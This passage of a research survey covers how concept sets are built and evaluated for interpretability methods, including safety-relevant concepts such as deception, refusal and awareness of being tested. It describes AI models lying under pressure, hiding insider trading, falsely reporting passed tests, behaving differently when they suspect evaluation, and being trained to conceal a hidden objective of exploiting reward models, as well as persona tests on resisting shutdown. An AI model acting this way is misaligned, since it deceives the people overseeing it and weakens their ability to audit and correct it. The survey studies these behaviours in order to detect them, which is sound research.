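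The multi-task version also had the best average over all five entity types, with 60.1 on unseen entities and 65.6 on unseen prompt wordings. The original search scored 56.5 and 57.3, and the SAEs 48.6 and 46.8. As with the original search's lead on CausalGym, part of this lead may come from training on what the benchmark measures. The SAEs had no such training, and they were small by later standards, with 16,384 features each.

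### What RAVEL's average conceals

A method that changed nothing would have a cause score near 0 and an isolation score a little below 100, so its overall score would be just under 50. That is about the same as the SAEs' average and better than the 40.5 that Huang and colleagues got by replacing the entire activation. For the language of unseen cities, the SAE scored 91.8 on isolation and 5.0 on cause. The other attributes stayed the same mainly because the SAE changed so little. The two scores therefore need to be reported separately.

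The choice of entity types can reverse the ranking. On unseen cities, the multi-task version beats the original search by 73.4 to 62.1. On unseen verbs, it loses by 49.5 to 51.8, and neither method isolates the target attribute. When that attribute is the verb's past tense, the original search has a cause score of 92.0 and an isolation score of 11.9, which means it changes almost everything about the verb. The multi-task version changes almost nothing, with scores of 1.2 and 88.4. The past tense may be so hard to separate from the verb's other attributes because each of the 986 verbs has its own past-tense form, so the form nearly identifies the verb.

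Huang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the attributes from an early layer. On new prompts containing entities seen in training, accuracy was at least 99% for every attribute. With new entities, it fell to 78% for a city's country, 60% for its language and 0% for a verb's past tense. A classifier can score well on familiar entities by memorizing the answer for each one, such as France for Paris, without finding a general representation of countries.

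None of the five methods trained with attribute labels could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five failed on the same pairs despite having different training objectives, which is some evidence that the model stores these attributes together, though the methods may be too weak to separate them.

A more basic objection to the isolation score is that it penalizes some valid inferences. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that came to treat Paris as a Japanese city should place it in Asia. RAVEL counts that as an error, whereas some benchmarks for editing facts test whether the model draws such inferences. The isolation score makes sense for finding separate parts of a representation, but not for changing a belief and having the model reason consistently from it. The results also come from single runs on one model, and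 re-runs of the benchmark have been noisy.

### Twelve kinds of hazardous response

For safety, researchers might hope to borrow a list of harms in the way that they borrow relations from Wikidata. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe one produced by MLCommons, a nonprofit association known for its benchmarks of computing speed. An open working group, made up mostly of researchers and engineers, chose the categories by consensus. The purpose was to grade chatbots, from "Poor" to "Excellent", on how they respond to prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. Version 1.0 has twelve categories:

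- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which are harmful only in some applications: sexual content and specialized advice (on elections, finance, health or law).

A response's topic alone does not determine whether it falls into one of these categories. A response may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it, and a character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank. Medical advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, whether or not it is accurate. A probe trained to separate texts about crime from texts about cooking would therefore detect the topic, not whether a response violates the standard. Permitted responses make good hard negatives.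 For instance, a news report about a fraud can be paired with a response that helps someone commit one.

Each prompt belongs to one of twelve categories, but annotators decide only whether the response is unacceptable under any of them. A response to a prompt about hate could be labeled unacceptable only because it breaks the rule on privacy. To use the data as a concept set, with a separate detector trained or tested for each category, researchers have to label the responses again.

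AILuminate has unusually strong protection against gaming. It has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, with 1,000 per category in each set. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential, publishes only a tenth of the practice set and holds further prompts in reserve. It also conceals which language models judge the responses, so developers can't use the same models to filter their chatbot's output. The categories are public, though, so the official score measures performance on new prompts about known hazards, not on new kinds of hazard.

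### Persona behaviours

Anthropic's Model-Written Evaluations come closer to describing a model's own tendencies. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had language models write the test questions so that they could find out faster how behaviour changes as models grow and receive more training. Of the paper's 154 datasets, more than 130 concern persona behaviours, including personality traits such as agreeableness and narcissism; political, religious and ethical views; and potentially dangerous goals such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down.

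Each persona dataset consists of short statements that someone with a given trait would or would not make, and the model has to answer whether it would make them too. Human raters agreed with most of the labels, but they judged whether each statement fits the trait. A model can answer that it would resist being shut down without having that goal, for example because it is imitating robots from science fiction, and a model that does have the goal might deny it. The datasets are therefore good for testing whether a method can detect or steer stated attitudes, but they are weaker evidence about what the model will do. Several of them also overlap because they concern closely related wishes to avoid being shut down or altered.

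### Harmful text and states of a model

Interpretability researchers interested in safety often want to detect something that the text may not reveal. Deception, refusal and awareness of being tested can each be a topic of a text or a state of the model that processes or writes it, and either can occur without the other.

| Concept | Present in the text only | Present as a state of the model |
|---|---|---|
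| Deception | The model summarizes a novel about a con man. | The model reports that a file is empty after reading its contents. |
| Refusal | The model translates a letter that turns down a job applicant. | The model is about to decline a request but has not yet written a word. |
| Awareness of being tested | The model explains how crash tests work. | The model treats a request as staged and behaves more cautiously. |

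A detector trained on stories about liars might respond to a con man but miss a false report about a file. AILuminate doesn't help, since its categories apply to the content of responses and none of them covers such a report.

Since 2025, several studies have built concept sets for states of the model, usually starting from a few states of practical concern. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) trained probes on a model instructed to answer honestly or dishonestly. It tested them on situations such as the model hiding insider trading from its employer, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) introduced a procedure that turns a trait's name and description into contrasting prompts and derives a direction from them. It concentrated on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. *Probing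 and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) trained probes to separate evaluation prompts from prompts typical of real use.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers a single concept, lying, in more depth. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, and differ in the reason for lying and what the lie is about. Existing lie detectors consistently missed some types of lie, especially where the transcript alone did not show whether the model had lied. A researcher who tested only one type could have concluded that the detectors worked much better.

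Anthropic's 2026 study of 171 emotion words used the longest list among the works discussed here, but it left out deception, refusal and awareness of being tested. No published taxonomy appears to cover all such states the way Universal Dependencies covers grammatical relations. The two dimensions of *Liars' Bench* are a start toward a taxonomy of lying. For the rest, researchers still choose the states, situations and labels themselves, a freedom that a taxonomy is supposed to remove.

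### Why these labels are harder

Suppose a model working as a programmer reports that all the tests passed, although two failed. It might have never opened the log, misread it, recognized the failures and hidden them, or been playing a dishonest programmer at the user's request. The report is the same in each case, and anyone can establish that it is false. Whether the model was deceiving depends on what it represented about the tests and why it wrote the report, which is what a deception detector is meant to identify.

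As with noisy emotion labels, mislabelled cases can give the wrong detector a higher score. Suppose 100 false reports are labelled as deceptive, but 40 of them are honest mistakes. A perfect detector of deception would separate these reports from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, while a detector of any false statement would score 1.00.

Awareness of being tested is similarly hard to label. A researcher knows which prompts came from an evaluation, but the model may not recognize them as tests, and it may suspect a test where there is none. A probe that separates evaluation prompts from other prompts might be detecting their style rather than the model's awareness. Refusal is easier to label, because the researcher can let the model finish and see whether it declines.

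Factual recall also depends on what the model knows, but researchers can check that by asking it. A model that answers "France" to several phrasings of the same question almost certainly has the information, and it has no apparent reason to hide it. Researchers who suspect deception can't rely on the model's answers in the same way. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are useful but not sufficient on their own.

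### Replies to the labelling problem

The simplest workaround is to tell the model to lie, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did for their training data, so that the researcher knows which answers are deliberately false. But a probe trained this way may detect the instruction, or a kind of role-play, instead of the intention to mislead. Testing it on situations without such an instruction is an improvement, though someone still has to label them.

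*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no obvious reason to lie. If the model contradicts its answers to neutral questions when a prompt makes the truth inconvenient, the benchmark counts the contradiction as a lie. This separates lying from ignorance far better than checking only whether its answers are true. But the method assumes that the neutral answers are sincere and that the model's belief stays the same between prompts, and an elaborate prompt could change that belief.

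Researchers can also decide the answer in advance by training a model to keep a known secret. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracle on twenty such models with secret words, and there are similar tests of NLAs. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its responses and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked.

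Planted secrets are the closest this area has to factual labels. A model that gives accurate hints about "moon" without ever writing the word must be using some information about it, so a researcher can check an explanation against the secret. But the label applies to the model as a whole and doesn't show that the secret is active at a particular token, so a describer that leaves it out there may be right. Training that plants a secret can also leave traces that a naturally acquired goal would not, which could make planted secrets easier to find. Even if each label is reliable, 14 behaviours chosen by one group are a small, hand-picked concept set.

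## Concept sets drawn from a model's own features

People chose every entry on the lists of 27 emotions and 14 hidden behaviours. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply a much longer list without anyone choosing the entries. Its dictionary has thousands of features, and a language model can label each feature by describing what the texts that activate it most have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, publishes such labels. Researchers can sample a few hundred of them at random, which leaves little room for favouring easy concepts over hard ones.

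Wu and colleagues built AxBench this way. They sampled automatic feature labels, such as "references to river landscapes" (an invented example), and had a language model write test texts to fit each one. If a label misdescribes its feature, the texts are still a fair test for a probe, which learns the concept from examples, but the SAE is tested on a concept that its feature may never have represented.

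### From a label to a test item

The benchmark's main concept set, Concept500, has 500 concepts for each of four tasks. Each task concerns one layer of Gemma 2 2B or Gemma 2 9B, and its concepts come from the labels of an SAE trained on that layer. For each concept, the procedure is as follows:

1. A language model assigns the concept to a genre: text, code or math.
2. The same model answers instructions from that genre and works the concept into its answers, which become the positive examples.
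3. These answers and others without the concept make up 144 training examples, half of them positive.
4. About 72 further examples, including hard negatives, are for scoring detection.
5. For steering, researchers change the activations while Gemma answers ordinary instructions, and an LLM judge rates the output.

The hard negatives use words with more than one meaning. For river landscapes, the language model might pick "bank" and write a passage about a lender.

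A detector could score well by recognizing a response's genre instead of the concept being tested. The positives for a code concept all answer coding instructions, while the ordinary negatives answer instructions from all three genres. If the negatives were divided equally among the genres, a detector that only recognized code would score the positives above two-thirds of the negatives and tie them with the rest, for an AUROC of 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83.

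Wu and colleagues score a passage by averaging the scores that a method gives to its tokens. This can work against features that are active on very few tokens. Suppose a feature scores 8 on the one relevant token in a 100-token passage and 0 on the rest. The passage scores 0.08, so it would rank below a passage that lacks the concept but scores 0.1 on every token. Using the highest token score instead would rank the two passages correctly, but it would make the result depend more on single stray tokens.

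In one of the steering examples, the judge rated the output 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance to the instruction and 2 for fluency. The harmonic mean divides the number of ratings by the sum of their reciprocals:

3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 3/2 = 1.5

The ordinary mean would be 1.67. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the weakest rating.

None of the three ratings measures variety, so a direction for "cities" that made the model write about Paris every time could score perfectly on all three. *MAxBench* (2026), which tests concepts made up of many instances, therefore adds a fourth rating for diversity to the harmonic mean. It also counts how often a steered model names instances not among the examples used to find the direction. Even directions fitted only to those examples sometimes produced new instances, so they had captured something more general than a list of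 names.

Concept16K, a list of about 16,000 concepts, comes from the same kind of labels. Wu and colleagues used it to train their description-to-direction network, and also to learn one direction per concept. Those directions form a dictionary comparable in size to a small SAE's, but the meaning of each entry is fixed before training.

### The average results

The table shows averages over the four tasks. The rankings vary somewhat from one model to the other.

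| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | none |
| SAE, feature with the sampled label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means, the probe and ReFT-r1 detected concepts best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Wu and colleagues introduced the ReFT-r1 method with the benchmark. Prompting means asking a model in plain English either to judge whether a text contains the concept or to include the concept in its answer.

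An average steering score is hard to interpret because it mixes failures with partial successes. If every successful output earned 1.5 and every other output earned 0, prompting would succeed about 60% of the time, ReFT-r1 36% and the SAE 11%. Prompting steers best in this test, but it doesn't involve the activations, so its score is not evidence of what the model represents.

The SAE's detection score is surprisingly low given that the concepts come from its own labels. The two SAE rows help explain why. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the feature that best separated them, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to difference in means. Much of the shortfall therefore came from matching features to concepts by their labels, not from a lack of useful features in the dictionary. But someone who has labelled examples could train a probe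 instead, which scored higher still. Using labelled examples to choose the feature also did not improve steering.

Wu and colleagues checked whether SAEs would do better when a concept is rare, as most concepts are in ordinary text. They measured F1 on balanced data and again with many more negatives than positives. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and the SAEs still performed poorly. Other researchers have since challenged these results, partly by changing the concepts.

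### What word counting reveals about the test

The bag-of-words classifier learns from the training examples which words go with the concept, and its AUROC is only 0.028 below that of difference in means. Difference in means, which uses the model's activations, therefore ranks the positive example above the negative one in about three more of every hundred pairs.

The probes may still be responding to the meaning of each passage rather than merely counting words. Both kinds of probe could get much the same score, because vocabulary and meaning usually indicate the same label, so the detection test can't distinguish them. An AUROC of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a concept as the model represents it.

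The hard negatives were supposed to prevent this, but they leave other clues. A passage about a lender contains "bank", and probably also "loan" and "interest", which seldom occur in descriptions of rivers, so word counts are often enough to tell the two apart. The sentence pairs with "ever" in the earlier example avoid this problem because both sentences contain exactly the same words, but few AxBench concepts would allow such pairs.

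Small differences near the top of the table therefore call for particular caution. A method could move from 0.92 to 0.94 because it picks up vocabulary slightly better. The gap between 0.695 and 0.914 is more informative, since an SAE feature with a suitable label should do at least as well as a list of words.

### The labels and the new method

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Part of the reason may be that a language model labels each feature from its most active examples. It can readily identify a word the examples share, but it may miss a shared tone or a step in an argument. The list also lacks any concept that the SAE failed to learn. Random sampling reproduces any bias in the labels, and sampling 5,000 instead of 500 would not remove it.

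The bias also helps explain why word counting does well. If many concepts amount to the presence of certain words, a word counter is close to the ideal detector for them. Its success on these concepts is weaker evidence of how well it would detect deception, which can occur in a report with no words that indicate it.

A second reason for caution is that the same paper introduces both AxBench and ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for each concept. During training, it adds this direction to the activations and adjusts it until the model assigns a higher probability to answers that contain the concept. It then uses the same direction to detect the concept in new texts. This suits AxBench well, since the benchmark tests both steering and detection and supplies training answers that contain the concept. Difference in means has no training step that rewards good steering.

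The paper's other results make deliberate favouritism unlikely. Prompting beats ReFT-r1 by a wide margin in steering, and Wu and colleagues chose to report the bag-of-words result, which makes their own detection scores less impressive. They tuned the methods' settings on ten concepts that overlap with Concept500. Even if this had raised the scores on all ten by 0.1, the average over 500 would have risen by only 0.002. But a setting that works for ten automatic labels will probably suit other automatic labels too, and it may work less well for emotions or facts. A ranking by people who had no part in any of the methods, on concepts from a different source, would be better evidence for ReFT-r1.

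### Atlas, a library built from documents

Researchers can also extract a long list of concepts from documents, without looking at any model's activations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* because they needed a large body of text with concept labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model whose predictions pass through named concepts.

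They found the existing lists unsuitable. One had 40,000 entries based on the most frequent words in a collection of American English, but single words can't express topics that take several sentences to develop. Lists for tasks such as sentiment analysis were too narrow. They also rejected SAE features, because a feature may not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

Their own library, Atlas, began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code. They cut these into 44 million short chunks, and a language model tagged each chunk with its topics, purpose and tone. A program then grouped the tags, about 14 million different ones, into 80,000 clusters by meaning. A language model rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and about 17,000 clusters failed. The same model named the remaining clusters, and the researchers merged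 near-duplicates.

The final library contains 33,732 concepts. About 33,606 came from the clusters, and the rest came from short fixed lists that the researchers added: roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to AI alignment. The researchers arranged the concepts under the subject headings of the Library of Congress classification, which many American research libraries use to shelve books. The concepts fall under about 2,600 of its 6,517 headings, at up to nine levels of detail.

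A benchmark designer can use these headings to take equal numbers of concepts from each branch or to report the branches separately. A random sample of 500 would contain about 190 concepts from science, which accounts for 38% of the total, and only about one such sample in nine would include any of the eight alignment labels. AxBench has only three broad genres, which makes such imbalances harder to see.

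### How people judged the Atlas labels

Because a language model named the clusters, some names might sound sensible without matching anything in the texts. Madsen and colleagues tested this with people. For each concept, they listed the words that are unusually common in its chunks, as measured by lift, which is a word's frequency in those chunks divided by its overall frequency. If "ballot" made up 4% of the words in chunks about one concept but 0.1% of all words, its lift would be 40.

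In the first phase, nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They named each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognizable concept. They gave 4 or 5 in 55% of cases, 3 in 27%, and 1 or 2 in 17%. The participants did not read the chunks, so the low ratings may reflect either poor concepts or uninformative word lists.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted each list, without knowing where the names came from. These included the Atlas name, names that other participants had written, and names that belonged to similar concepts.

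| Source of the name | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| Other participants | 3.50 | 402 |
| Concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| Nearby concept under the library headings | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

When raters scored both an Atlas name and a human one for the same list, the Atlas name scored higher with a probability of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). This is good evidence that the names are meaningful, and the comparison with similar concepts makes the test demanding. But the second phase covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. It also tested the names, whereas a benchmark requires knowing whether a particular text contains the concept.

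Madsen and colleagues relied mostly on an LLM judge, which rated 12.2 million pairs of concept and chunk for relevance. It gave 98% of them at least 2 out of 5. A rating of 2 means that the concept is minimally present, so many of these chunks would make poor positive examples. As a check, humans rated a sample of 50 chunks. The data also lack verified negatives, since a chunk with no label for a concept may still contain it. A benchmark designer who borrowed the list would have to find clearer positives and confirm the negatives.

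Atlas is attractive as a source of test concepts mainly because no explanation method helped to produce it, whereas AxBench takes its list from the dictionary of an SAE that it also tests. Atlas's chunks are long enough to express a topic or a manner of writing. But Atlas is biased towards the concepts that a language model tends to tag in a document. Its filter may also have removed vague but important concepts along with the nonsense, much as the pilot rounds of GoEmotions removed emotions that raters found difficult.

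### Features that are not on the list

Unsupervised methods are not given a list of concepts to find, and two methods, or two runs of the same method, can produce different sets of features for the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of their features were shared.

Drawing the concepts from one SAE's dictionary favors that SAE. Suppose that SAEs A and B are equally good and share 30% of their features, and that each scores 0.9 on concepts it has a feature for and 0.7 on concepts for which it has only a related feature. On a list made from A's features, A averages 0.9 and B averages 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76. The scores are reversed on a list made from B's features, so neither list shows that one SAE is better.

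Random starting points are not the only problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes work by Leask and colleagues (2025) on whether SAEs find a single correct set of units, one that is the same in every run, contains all the necessary features and has no features that can be divided further. They found evidence against all three properties. They moved features between SAEs of different sizes and found that smaller dictionaries leave out information that larger ones contain. They also trained a second SAE on the features of the first and were able to split many of them. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, Germany and fame. A concept list taken from the first dictionary would count "Einstein" as one concept, and a method that found only the parts would seem to have missed it.

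*Position* (2025) defends SAEs by arguing that their negative results concern concepts known in advance, while their positive results mostly concern discovering unknown ones. A probe can't discover an unknown concept, because someone first has to name the concept and label examples. Movva and colleagues (2025) use SAEs to form hypotheses about text. They look for features that predict an outcome, such as which headlines attract more clicks, and then test the hypotheses on new data. A method tested on a fixed list of concepts gets no credit for finding a pattern that nobody thought to include.

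The objection does not excuse every poor result. AxBench used labels from the SAEs it tested, so missing features can't explain their low scores there, although wrong labels could. *Position* also cites an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a place is in New York City, and simple methods beat SAEs on those too. Whether a shared list is fair depends largely on the use. An auditor who wants to detect deception needs a method that does so, however many other interesting features a dictionary contains. But a low score on a known list may not matter much to an analyst who wants to know what else a model has learned.

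Researchers can instead test each method on the concepts it finds. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) does this for a method that looks for groups of neurons that are active together. The method approximates a large table of neuron activations by combining two smaller ones, one listing the groups and the other recording how strongly each group contributes to each token. A language model then described each group, and the researchers tested whether the group responded to new sentences that fitted the description. More than three-quarters of the groups responded more strongly to these sentences than to neutral ones.

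For steering, they compared 100 of these groups with 100 randomly chosen SAE features on each layer. They tried seven strengths in both directions and kept each feature's best result. Their method outscored the SAEs on every layer tested, but the two were tested on different concepts. One of their examples was a feature for the word "resonate". A method that found only simple features like this one might score well on its own list without explaining much of the model.

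Shafran and colleagues reduced this problem by also fitting a difference in means to every concept, whether the concept came from their method or from an SAE. Difference in means should score higher on an easier list, so a reader can compare each unsupervised method with this supervised baseline on the same concepts. Their method often matched or beat difference in means. This is fairer than comparing raw averages from different lists, but it covers only the features that each method found, so a method could do well while missing most of what the model represents.

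## How the number of concepts affects error and overfitting

The concept sets discussed so far range from the three traits in *Persona Vectors* to AxBench's 500 concepts per task. On a small set, one method can beat another just because the concepts happen to suit it. A small set also makes it easier to tune a method to the test concepts. Simple formulas show how quickly both problems shrink as the set grows.

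### Concepts as a sample

Psychologists who study language faced the same difficulty decades ago. Suppose an experimenter shows 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 people, who recognize the nouns faster. The usual statistical test treated the people as a sample from a larger population, but treated the words as if they were the only ones in the language. A significant result meant that other people would probably recognize these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs, but it was weak evidence about nouns and verbs in general, because the experimenter might have picked easy nouns.

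In 1973, Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy and argued for tests that treat both the people and the words as samples. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that allowed for only one source of variation gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

The concepts in a concept benchmark correspond to the words in Clark's argument, and the test sentences correspond to the people. Adding more past-tense sentences therefore gives no evidence about how well a method works on deception.

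Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies similar reasoning to tests of language models. He assumes that the questions in a test are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The average score then estimates the population average, and its standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value.

The standard error assumes that concepts are picked at random, which hardly anyone does. AxBench comes close, but it samples from a biased list of labels. No formula can correct for a habit of choosing easy concepts, so the standard error is best understood as the uncertainty that would remain if the selection had been fair. Claims that don't extend beyond the tested concepts don't need this standard error. Examples include an auditor's claim about detecting only deception, or a claim restricted to AILuminate's twelve hazard categories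 when the test includes all twelve.

### The error in a comparison of two methods

Suppose that researchers run methods A and B on the same K concepts and subtract B's score from A's on each one. If the concepts are independent draws and the differences have variance σ² across the population, the variance of their sum is Kσ², because the variances of independent quantities add up. The mean is the sum divided by K, which divides the variance by K²:

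Var(mean difference) = Kσ² / K² = σ² / K

Nobody knows σ, so researchers use s, the standard deviation of the differences they observed. Taking the square root gives the standard error:

SE = s / √K

For example, suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that A's leads over B on ten concepts are 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0.20, 0, 0, −0.15, −0.25 and −0.35. The mean lead is 0.10, the standard deviation s is 0.30, and the standard error is 0.30 / √10, or 0.095. A 95% confidence interval extends about 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, from −0.12 to 0.32, so A could be much better than B or somewhat worse.

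The next table still uses s = 0.3. The last column gives the gap that a test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, calculated with Miller's formula. The formula slightly underestimates this gap for the smallest sets.

| Concepts | Standard error | 95% margin | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | ±0.21 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.067 | ±0.14 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.042 | ±0.09 | 0.12 |
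| 100 | 0.030 | ±0.06 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.013 | ±0.03 | 0.04 |

Going from 10 concepts to 500 multiplies the work by 50 but reduces the error only about sevenfold, so detecting small gaps takes many concepts. In one of Miller's examples, where the differences have a variance of 1/9, detecting a gap of 0.03 takes about 969 independent questions. With a standard deviation of s = 0.3, detecting the same gap would take about 785 concepts.

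The value 0.3 is only an example, and researchers should calculate s from their own results. s will be smaller if the two methods are similar, or if their detection scores are all close to 1. Running both methods on the same concepts also reduces the error, because a concept that is hard for both has little effect on the difference between them. If the two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them concept by concept halves the variance of the difference. Miller recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors. Paired standard errors would be most informative when methods are tested on small subsets of AxBench, as some papers have done to save money.

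If researchers test K concepts chosen at random from a finite list of N and make a claim only about that list, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − K/N). For example, testing ten of twelve hazard categories would reduce the standard error from 0.095 to 0.039.

### Why more examples do not solve the problem

Part of the variation in the differences is real, since A may truly be better than B at joy and worse at past tense. The rest is noise from using a limited number of examples. Let τ² be the variance of the true differences across concepts, v the variance of the difference on a single example, and n the number of examples per concept. Then

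SE² = (τ² + v/n) / K

Adding examples reduces only v/n, while adding concepts reduces both parts. Suppose that τ² is 0.08, v is 0.25 and each of ten concepts has 25 examples. The variance is then 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09, which gives s = 0.3 and a standard error of 0.095. A researcher who can afford ten times as many examples has two options:

- 250 examples for each of the same ten concepts reduce the standard error to 0.090.
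- 25 examples for each of 100 concepts reduce it to 0.030.

Even with unlimited examples of the ten concepts, the standard error would be 0.089. Miller makes the same point about asking a model each question several times. Repetition removes the randomness in the model's answers, but only using more questions averages out the variation between questions.

Treating all the examples as independent repeats Clark's fallacy and understates the standard error. A researcher who pooled the original 250 examples would calculate a standard error of √(0.33 / 250), or 0.036, which is less than half the correct value.

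Extra examples still help when the result for a single concept matters. Some methods also score differently when retrained with another random seed, and neither more examples nor more concepts fully removes that error.

### Concepts that come in families

The formula s / √K assumes that every concept provides independent evidence. In practice, if A beats B on annoyance, it will probably beat B on anger too. Suppose that the concepts fall into families of m, that the differences for two concepts in the same family have a correlation of r, and that different families are independent. Each concept now has m − 1 relatives, and each such pairing adds a covariance of rσ² to the variance of the sum:

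Var(mean difference) = [Kσ² + K(m − 1)rσ²] / K² = (σ² / K) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)r the design effect. Dividing K by it gives the number of independent concepts that would carry the same information. With 60 concepts in four families of 15 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, so the 60 concepts carry as much information as about 16 independent ones. The table compares this design with others, again with s = 0.3.

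| Families × concepts in each | Total | Design effect | Equivalent independent concepts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 15 | 60 | 3.8 | 16 | 0.075 |
| 12 × 5 | 60 | 1.8 | 33 | 0.052 |
| 20 × 3 | 60 | 1.4 | 43 | 0.046 |
| 60 × 1 | 60 | 1.0 | 60 | 0.039 |
| 4 × 150 | 600 | 30.8 | 19 | 0.068 |

Adding 540 concepts to the original four families is equivalent to adding about four independent concepts. The effective total cannot exceed the number of families divided by r, which is 4 / 0.2 = 20, however large the families become. Spreading the original 60 concepts over more families helps much more.

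The correlation r refers to the methods' results, and two concepts with similar vectors inside a model can still give unrelated differences between A and B. Researchers have to estimate r from data, but four families are too few to estimate it well, so the analysis rests on the four family averages. With only four averages, a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors either way, or ±0.24. Treating the same 60 concepts as independent would give ±0.08.

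Miller gives a formula for grouped questions that doesn't require a common value of r. It takes each question's deviation from the overall mean, multiplies the deviations for every pair of questions in the same group, and adds the products to the variance. He applied it to Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 1.34 points when he accounted for the grouping and 0.44 when he ignored it. The first is about three times the second, so the 9,622 questions carried roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

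Researchers should sample benchmark concepts by family. They can list families first (such as emotions, verb forms, factual relations and kinds of deception), draw as many families as the budget allows, and take only a few concepts from each. Atlas's library headings make this easy. Near-duplicates, such as AxBench's several labels about errors in code, should count as one family.

Sampling by family also reduces error when the test covers every family and takes the same number of concepts from each. Differences between families then no longer contribute to the error, because the families were not chosen at random. The remaining standard error is s × √((1 − r) / K), or 0.035 for five concepts from each of twelve families, compared with 0.052 when the twelve are a sample from a larger number. The formula could apply to claims about BLiMP's twelve phenomena, but not to claims about English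 grammar as a whole.

### Picking the best of several versions

So far, we have assumed that A and B were fixed before the test. But a team usually tries several versions of its method and reports the best. Suppose it tries 20 versions that are all equally good on the whole population of concepts. Each measured score equals the same true average plus an error, so the team reports the version with the most favorable error.

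If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the chance that all 20 fall below z standard errors is Φ(z)²⁰, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single one does. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

∫ z × 20 φ(z) Φ(z)¹⁹ dz ≈ 1.87

where φ is the normal density. On average, the winner therefore looks 1.87 standard errors better than it is. With s = 0.3, this is 0.18 for 10 concepts and 0.025 for 500. The bias for ten concepts is large enough to turn a useless change into the main result of a paper.

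The bias increases slowly with the number of versions tried, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Trying a hundred versions on 500 concepts would give a smaller bias (0.034) than trying two versions on ten concepts (0.054).

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the versions of a method make independent errors and are equally good. Versions of one method tend to succeed and fail on the same concepts, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of ρ multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it from 0.18 to 0.06. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found this similarity among image classifiers and proved that it limits overfitting. The versions may also differ in quality. If one is far better than the others, it will win on almost any set of concepts, and luck will have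 little effect on the result.

A team can reasonably choose the version that scores best, but reporting the score it used to choose is a mistake because that score has selection bias. If the team then runs only the chosen version on a different set of concepts, the new score doesn't have this bias.

### When earlier scores shape later versions

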